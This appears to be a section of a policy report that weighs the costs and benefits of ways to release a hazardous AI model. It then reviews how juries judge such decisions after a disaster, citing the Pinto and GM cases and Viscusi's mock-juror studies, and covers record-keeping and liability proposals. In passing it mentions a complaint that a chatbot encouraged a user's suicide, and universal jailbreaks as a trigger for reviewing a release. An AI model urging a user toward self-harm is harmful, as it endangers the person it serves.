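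| Hosted, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Hosted, for trusted users only | $0.32 billion |

In the table, trusted access removes 99% of the harm that remains after filtering. These figures rest on the paper's guesses about how well each restriction works, and they leave out the benefits of AI to defenders. The paper's version of trusted access also shuts the public out of the model, which would cost far more than $50 million. The table gives a reason to measure how well tiered access works, but not to assume that it works as well as these figures suggest.

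The invented case also leaves out ordinary crimes such as phishing, which account for most of the estimated harm. If hosting this model avoided 1% of the difference between the first two rows, it would save $679 million a year, which would justify hosting even if there were no epidemic to prevent.

### If a regulator caps the probability

Under a cap, the developer chooses the most beneficial option whose risk is within the limit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies the same rule to the pace of AI development, selecting the policy that delays useful services least while keeping risk below a ceiling, without converting the risk into money.

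| Highest added probability allowed each year | Choice |
|---|---|
| 0.10% | Open weights |
| 0.05% | Hosted, refusal training |
| 0.01% | Hosted, with output filters |
| 0.009% | Hosted, with filters and tiered access |
| 0.005% | No release |

A cap of 0.01% leads to the same choice as balancing, but with no margin for error. If a new study raised the estimated risk with filters to 0.011%, the developer would have to add tiered access or withdraw the model. A cap of 0.05% lets the developer leave out filters that would avoid $300 million in harm at a cost of $100 million. The regulator could prevent this by also requiring developers to balance costs and benefits within the cap.

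With tiered access, the model is expected to cause eight deaths a year (0.008% of 100,000). Meeting the cap in the strictest row means withdrawing the model, which prevents those deaths but gives up $11.35 billion, or about $1.4 billion per death prevented.

### Where to spend effort

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the point at which hosting with filters stops being the best choice.

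| Input | Assumed value | Value at which the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit of the filtered model | $11.4 billion | Below $100 million: release nothing |
| Benefit lost to filters | $100 million | Above $300 million: host without them |
| Benefit lost by hosting | $500 million | Above $800 million: publish the weights |
| Added probability with open weights | 0.10% | Below 0.07%: publish the weights |
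| Remaining risk removed by tiered access | 20% | Above 50%: add it |
| Cost of the epidemic | $1 trillion | Below $667 billion: publish; above $2.5 trillion: add tiered access |

A detailed study of the model's total benefit would waste money, because the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 100 to change the result. The case for filters would also survive a large error in their estimated cost, which a developer can measure on its own traffic.

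The choice depends heavily on the size of the epidemic, but more research may not narrow the estimate much. The developer can instead compare the costs of being wrong. If the epidemic would kill 100,000 people, adding tiered access is a mistake that costs $30 million a year. If it would kill 2.5 million, leaving it out is a mistake that costs $450 million a year. The developer should add tiered access unless it is confident that the smaller figure is right.

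Its effectiveness is easier to study because the developer can hire testers to try to get past the identity checks with false papers, borrowed accounts and front companies, and count how many succeed.

The developer should spend most of its remaining effort on comparing publishing with hosting, because publishing cannot be undone and the assumed values are fairly close to the point where the choice changes. It needs a laboratory trial against the best open models already available and a survey of what users would lose without their own copies. It should also try a wide range of inputs before trusting any ranking. When Commey widened the ranges in the release model, controlled access came out best in 32.3% of cases, up from 7.7%.

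## How judges and juries assess the decision afterwards

Suppose the developer in the worked comparison estimates that hosting its model with output filters adds a 0.01% chance a year of the epidemic. It releases the model that way, and the epidemic happens. At the trial, the jurors know that 100,000 people have died, but they have to decide whether the release was reasonable at the time, when the company had estimated only a small probability of those deaths.

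A juror can rationally lose some faith in the developer's estimate after an epidemic. Before release, two equally credible experts might have put the yearly chance of one at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The epidemic was 100 times as likely if the second expert was right, so a juror who started out undecided between them should now be 99% sure that the second was right. The developer's figure was probably too low, but it was not necessarily careless. In a negligence case, the developer is liable only if a reasonable company would have reached a higher figure from the evidence available at the time.

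### Hindsight

Jurors find it hard to keep those two judgments separate. Lempert explains in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* that hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more likely in retrospect than it would have looked beforehand.

In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, participants considered whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. About three-quarters of those who decided beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of those who judged the city at a mock trial after a flood said it had been negligent not to take the precautions. Another group went through a procedure meant to counteract hindsight bias and judged the city about as harshly.

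Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, reviews a later experiment about a railway that wanted to carry toxic herbicides over a hazardous mountain track. One-third of the participants who decided before any accident would have kept the trains off the track, while two-thirds of those who knew that an accident had happened voted for punitive damages. Punitive damages require something worse than ordinary carelessness, so the second share should have been smaller than the first. But the two groups also received different background information, a flaw for which Feigenson cites Lempert, so the size of the gap is unreliable. Its direction agrees with other research, and Feigenson knows of no dependable way to keep knowledge of an accident from influencing jurors.

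### What happened in the Pinto case

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* is widely known as the story of a company that weighed lives against money. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stopped on a freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, the driver died, and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was seriously injured. The plaintiffs blamed the fuel filler pipe and the position of the tank behind the rear axle. The jury awarded about $3.1 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford mainly challenged the punitive award in its appeal, which is reproduced in Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages*, but the appeals court upheld the reduced sum in 1981.

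In the popular account, Ford calculated that letting people burn was cheaper than making an $11 change to each car. The figures come from a Ford memo that Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977) printed. The memo valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, a total of $49.5 million. The change would have cost $137 million.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected this account in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. The memo concerned fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, whereas Grimshaw's car was hit from behind. Ford wrote it in response to a regulation that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was considering, and it covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks, far more than the number of Pintos on the road. Ford did not use it to choose the Pinto's fuel tank. The economist W. Kip Viscusi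 writes in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) that the memo was used against Ford in court, but Schwartz writes that the trial judge kept it out of evidence. Schwartz also checked how many people had died in Pinto fires after rear-end crashes. The government counted 27 deaths, and WardsAuto notes that the toll was not in the thousands.

None of this proves the design was reasonable. The jury had better evidence than the memo, including Ford's crash tests, in which prototypes leaked fuel after rear impacts at about 21 miles an hour.

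The memo's main fault was valuing a life at only $200,000. Viscusi traces that figure to typical court awards, which mostly replace lost income, while Schwartz reports that it was NHTSA's own number. With the other figures unchanged, the safety measure would have been worth its cost if each death had been valued above about $690,000. That is roughly $5 million at today's prices, well below the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation now uses.

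General Motors (GM) made the same mistake. A 1973 memo by its engineer Edward Ivey also valued a death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth $2.20 per new car. Plaintiffs burned in a Chevrolet Malibu said that a safer tank position would have cost $8.59. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded them $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the trial judge later cut to about $1.1 billion. Viscusi calculates that at $7 million per death, prevention would have been worth $77 a car. A correct analysis would therefore have led GM to reject the design, so these verdicts don't show how jurors would treat a company that had analyzed the costs and benefits correctly.

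### Do jurors punish the weighing itself?

Viscusi gave 489 people eligible for jury service different versions of a story about burn deaths from a car's electrical system. In the story, the company had not adopted a new design that would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life saved. Viscusi published the results in *Corporate risk analysis* in 2000, and then tested two more versions on 206 people.

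| What the company had done | Share voting for punitive damages | Median punitive award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the compensation paid | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, NHTSA's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of why such studies are useful | 76% | $1 million |

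With each life valued at $3 million, the new design cost more than it was worth, so the company was not even negligent under Hand's formula. Participants who learned that the company had used the regulator's figure still set the highest awards. Viscusi suspects that they treated the $3 million as a starting point they felt they had to exceed.

Feigenson finds the result important but overstated. When measured by the geometric mean, which is less distorted by a few huge awards, doing an analysis raised the award by half rather than tenfold, and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Some participants may have thought that the only cost of the safer design was lower profits. Others may have been reminded of the Pinto. ExxonMobil, which has an interest in smaller punitive awards, helped fund the wider research programme.

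Viscusi's participants also answered alone, and discussion may make jurors harsher. In a related experiment with more than 500 mock juries, 83% of the juries that awarded money gave more than their median member had wanted before the discussion.

The last row of the table is the most useful for a developer. In that version, the company explained that similar studies had led it to add other safety features, and it had chosen changes that might save more lives for less money. The median award fell back to the level awarded against a company that had done no analysis.

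Decisions that leave a small chance of catastrophe are harder to defend in court. Viscusi reports in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that jurors made their largest errors in cases with a low probability and a large loss. In one experiment, an airline had not repaired a defect because the repair would have cost more than the accidents it was expected to prevent, and 84% of participants voted for punitive damages. Versions of the scenario included a 1-in-100,000 chance of 29 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 290, which have the same expected loss. Feigenson replies that people may reasonably call it reckless to leave so many lives at risk to save $500 on a cargo door. His argument is stronger for AI, because the experimenters supplied the probability as a fact, whereas a juror in an AI case has good reason to doubt a developer's claim that a disaster was a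 one-in-a-million event.

### One plaintiff and many absent users

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, described another source of distortion in a 1990 case about an escalator. A passenger was hurt when someone pressed the stop button. A harder-to-find button would have prevented this accident but endangered people who needed the escalator to stop quickly. Easterbrook observed that the injured passenger comes to court as "a person, not a probability", while the people whom the easy-to-find button protects are invisible.

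In the earlier example, a safeguard would cost 100 million users of a general-purpose model $2 each and prevent ten expected deaths a year. Before release, the comparison is $200 million against ten deaths. After an epidemic, the plaintiff's lawyer can compare $2 with the death of one particular person. Chrysler faced this comparison after six-year-old Sergio Jimenez was thrown from a minivan whose rear door had opened. A better latch cost 50 cents a vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling, and the jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. An appeals court later overturned the award.

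People harmed by a safeguard seldom sue. If a model refuses to help a volunteer repair a program and someone later breaks in, the volunteer can hardly prove that the refusal led to the break-in, and companies are rarely liable for failing to help.

Courts can also overlook harms that are spread widely. If a model helps criminals take $50 each from a million people, the loss is $50 million, but few victims would sue over $50. Courts are therefore better at noticing a concentrated injury than small gains or losses. A developer can partly correct this by calling witnesses who would otherwise be absent, such as a chemist whose work a broader filter would have stopped, and by producing figures from its own traffic.

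### What a judge can do

A judge can rule that the developer owed no duty, which ends the case before hindsight can affect anyone's view of the developer's decision. Ramakrishnan cites a comment in the Third Restatement of Torts that supports considering a no-duty rule when the plaintiff objects to a company making a product at all, because many other groups have a stake in whether the product is made. Ramakrishnan doubts that many judges would rule this way for a model that urged a child towards suicide or stole someone's property.

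Duty rulings are blunt, as the fertilizer cases showed. A judge usually does better to wait until both sides have produced their evidence, and then dismiss the claim if no reasonable jury could find that the proposed safeguard's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Waiting increases the developer's legal fees, but it means that someone examines the developer's reasoning.

If the case goes to trial, the wording of the jury instructions matters. Under California's general negligence instruction, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, but the instruction does not mention costs, probabilities or other users. The judge could add that jurors must use the information available on the release date and consider everyone the safeguard would have affected. Evidence from mock trials suggests that jurors may not follow such instructions. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*,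 found that mock jurors did not follow instructions meant to produce economically efficient awards. When other researchers gave mock juries four real cases in which courts had ruled out punitive damages, 58% of the juries voted to award them. Juries that paid less attention to the instructions were more likely to award them, which is at least a reason to make instructions short and clear.

Expert evidence may help more, because a judge can insist that experts estimate the risk as it appeared on the release date, give a range, and say how much of the harm the named safeguard would have prevented. But plaintiffs may struggle to find an expert. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the independent testing organisations, and that some probably still hold shares in those developers. The organisations also depend on the developers'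 goodwill for access to models. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from a model's plainly flawed behaviour would reduce this difficulty in a case about a chatbot that encouraged suicide, but it would do little for the victims of a criminal who used a model that worked as designed.

After a verdict, judges can reduce or overturn punitive awards, as they did in *Grimshaw*. Viscusi found that state judges were less likely than jurors to make errors about risk. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, counted 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million and found that juries had made 95% of them. That share is weak evidence by itself because juries decide most injury trials, but a 1996 survey of state courts also found that juries awarded punitive damages more often than judges did, and in larger amounts.

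Part of the reason may be that jurors have no scale to work from. In one experiment using the same facts, the median award was $15 million when the plaintiff's lawyer suggested $15 million to $50 million, and $50 million when the lawyer suggested $50 million to $150 million. Cass Sunstein, one of the researchers, recommends giving whoever sets the amount a list of awards in comparable cases, but there would be few such cases for the first AI catastrophe.

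### Why a company may prefer not to know

If jurors punish written analysis, companies will write less of it. Viscusi describes a GM memo that told staff to keep "judgment words" out of their reports. The forbidden words included "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "Titanic" and "you're toast". GM officials classed a faulty ignition switch as a matter of customer convenience. Preventing the 13 deaths that GM itself counted, valued at $9.1 million each, would have been worth $118 million, more than the estimated $100 million cost of a recall. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which would raise the value of preventing the deaths to $455 million. Viscusi cannot prove that fear of lawsuits produced this culture, but calls it a reasonable hypothesis.

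AI developers have the same incentive as drug companies, but no comparable regulator makes them test their models. Some test anyway, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not remove the problem. Evidence that a company knew of a danger would still expose it to punitive damages, and evidence that its product caused the harm would become even more costly because the plaintiff would need to prove little else.

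Publishing the weights can mean that this evidence is never recorded, because nobody logs what downloaders do. The expected losses from the worked comparison show how large the effect could be. Suppose the developer could pay any award, and victims could prove which model the criminal had used in 90% of cases if the developer hosted it, but in only 5% if the developer had published the weights.

| Release | Expected harm a year | Expected damages under strict liability | Expected damages under negligence |
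|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with output filters | $100 million | $90 million | $0 |
| Open weights | $1 billion | $50 million | $50 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would pay less for doing ten times the harm. Under negligence, it would pay more for publishing the model than for hosting it with filters, because only publishing was unreasonable in that example. The example illustrates Ramakrishnan's argument, which holds if courts judge the method of release correctly. Even then, $50 million is a weak deterrent against $1 billion of harm.

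Courts can relax the requirement to prove causation. In a 1962 case that Ramakrishnan cites, a ship's captain chose not to search for a crew member who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but a federal appeals court made the shipowner pay in full.

In cases about DES, a drug given to pregnant women, courts let plaintiffs who could not identify the manufacturer recover from several companies according to their market shares. That would be harder with open-weight models because, unlike DES pills, they aren't interchangeable. They differ in how useful they are to criminals, and download counts don't show which ones criminals prefer.

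### Making companies keep and share the evidence

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would require a developer to keep records for at least six years after deployment or release, including logs of the model's behaviour, test results, incident reports and records of who could override the model or shut it down. If the developer failed to produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. A developer that ran no tests would have no results to produce, so it could not safely avoid the rule by skipping them.

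The rule has two gaps. The developer has no logs from downloaded copies, so a court would have to decide whether releasing a model in a form that creates none counts as failing to produce them. People can also still be using published weights after six years, when the developer may lawfully have deleted its tests.

The bill also tells courts to consider whether the developer documented any decision to release a model despite known risks. Viscusi's participants punished companies for this kind of document. Viscusi proposes a safe harbour as a remedy. If a company followed the government's methods and value of life, and its analysis showed that a safety feature was not worth its cost, the company could show the analysis to the jury but the plaintiff could not introduce it. A company that left out a feature its analysis favoured would have no protection.

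A safe harbour could work for cars, because regulators have long records of crashes. For a rare AI catastrophe, the estimated probability matters more than the value placed on a life, and a developer could qualify for the protection by choosing a low probability. A safe harbour for AI would therefore need an outside body to check the estimate. Viscusi suggests a similar check for cars, with companies filing their analyses for the Department of Transportation to approve.

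Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer that harmed someone had failed to look for such harms, disclose them, or hire competent independent testers. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had not used outside testers, or had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the disaster. These rules would make it more expensive for a company to remain ignorant of risks than to learn about them, but only if it lost in court.

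Partly for that reason, Ramakrishnan wants developers to have a legal duty to investigate their risks before release, and independent firms or officials to have the right to check the work. Ramakrishnan argued in 2024 that such regulation might be premature, but changed position because highly dangerous abilities are now emerging. An inspector with a legal right of access would not need the developer's goodwill. A company that must test regardless of its lawyers' advice also gains much less from not knowing its risks.

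### What a defensible record contains

Until such a law exists, a developer must decide for itself what to record. The record should let a stranger reconstruct the choice as it looked when the developer made it. The following entry is for the invented developer's decision to release its model at all, assuming an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. The probability range is also invented.

| Part of the record | Entry |
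|---|---|
| Decision | Host the model with filters and tiered access |
| Alternatives considered | Open weights; hosting without filters; filters alone; no release |
| Estimates | Added chance of the epidemic 0.008% a year, range 0.001% to 0.06%; benefit $11.35 billion a year |
| Reason for rejecting "no release" | It would avoid $2 billion of expected loss a year and give up $11.35 billion |
| Weakest point | At the top of the range, it would avoid $15 billion |
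| Triggers for review | A central estimate above 0.02%; a universal jailbreak; a trial in which the model makes novices much more successful in the laboratory |

In the entry, the developer admits that its decision would be wrong if the highest estimate were right. A plaintiff would quote that admission, but omitting it would be worse, because the plaintiff's expert would find the weakness anyway and the omission would look like concealment. The developer would answer that it can withdraw a hosted model and had decided in advance what evidence would make it do so.

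The record should describe costs as losses to users and third parties, and give examples, because jurors may otherwise assume that the company was protecting its profits. It should value lives at the government's current figure. Viscusi's experiment suggests that a higher value may increase a punitive award, but low values led Ford and GM to reject safety measures that were worth having.

A Ford document described a $2 million cost difference as "marginal", meaning additional, and a Georgia court cited the document in upholding an $8 million punitive award. A developer that writes about "marginal risk" should explain the term so that readers don't take it to mean "minor".

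Objections from staff belong in the record, with the reasons for overruling them. The Raine family's complaint alleges that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. If a company had good reasons for such a decision, a note written that week would be far more convincing than testimony years later. If the record lists a universal jailbreak as a trigger for reopening the decision, and testers find one but nobody reopens it, the record will prove that the company knew it should have.
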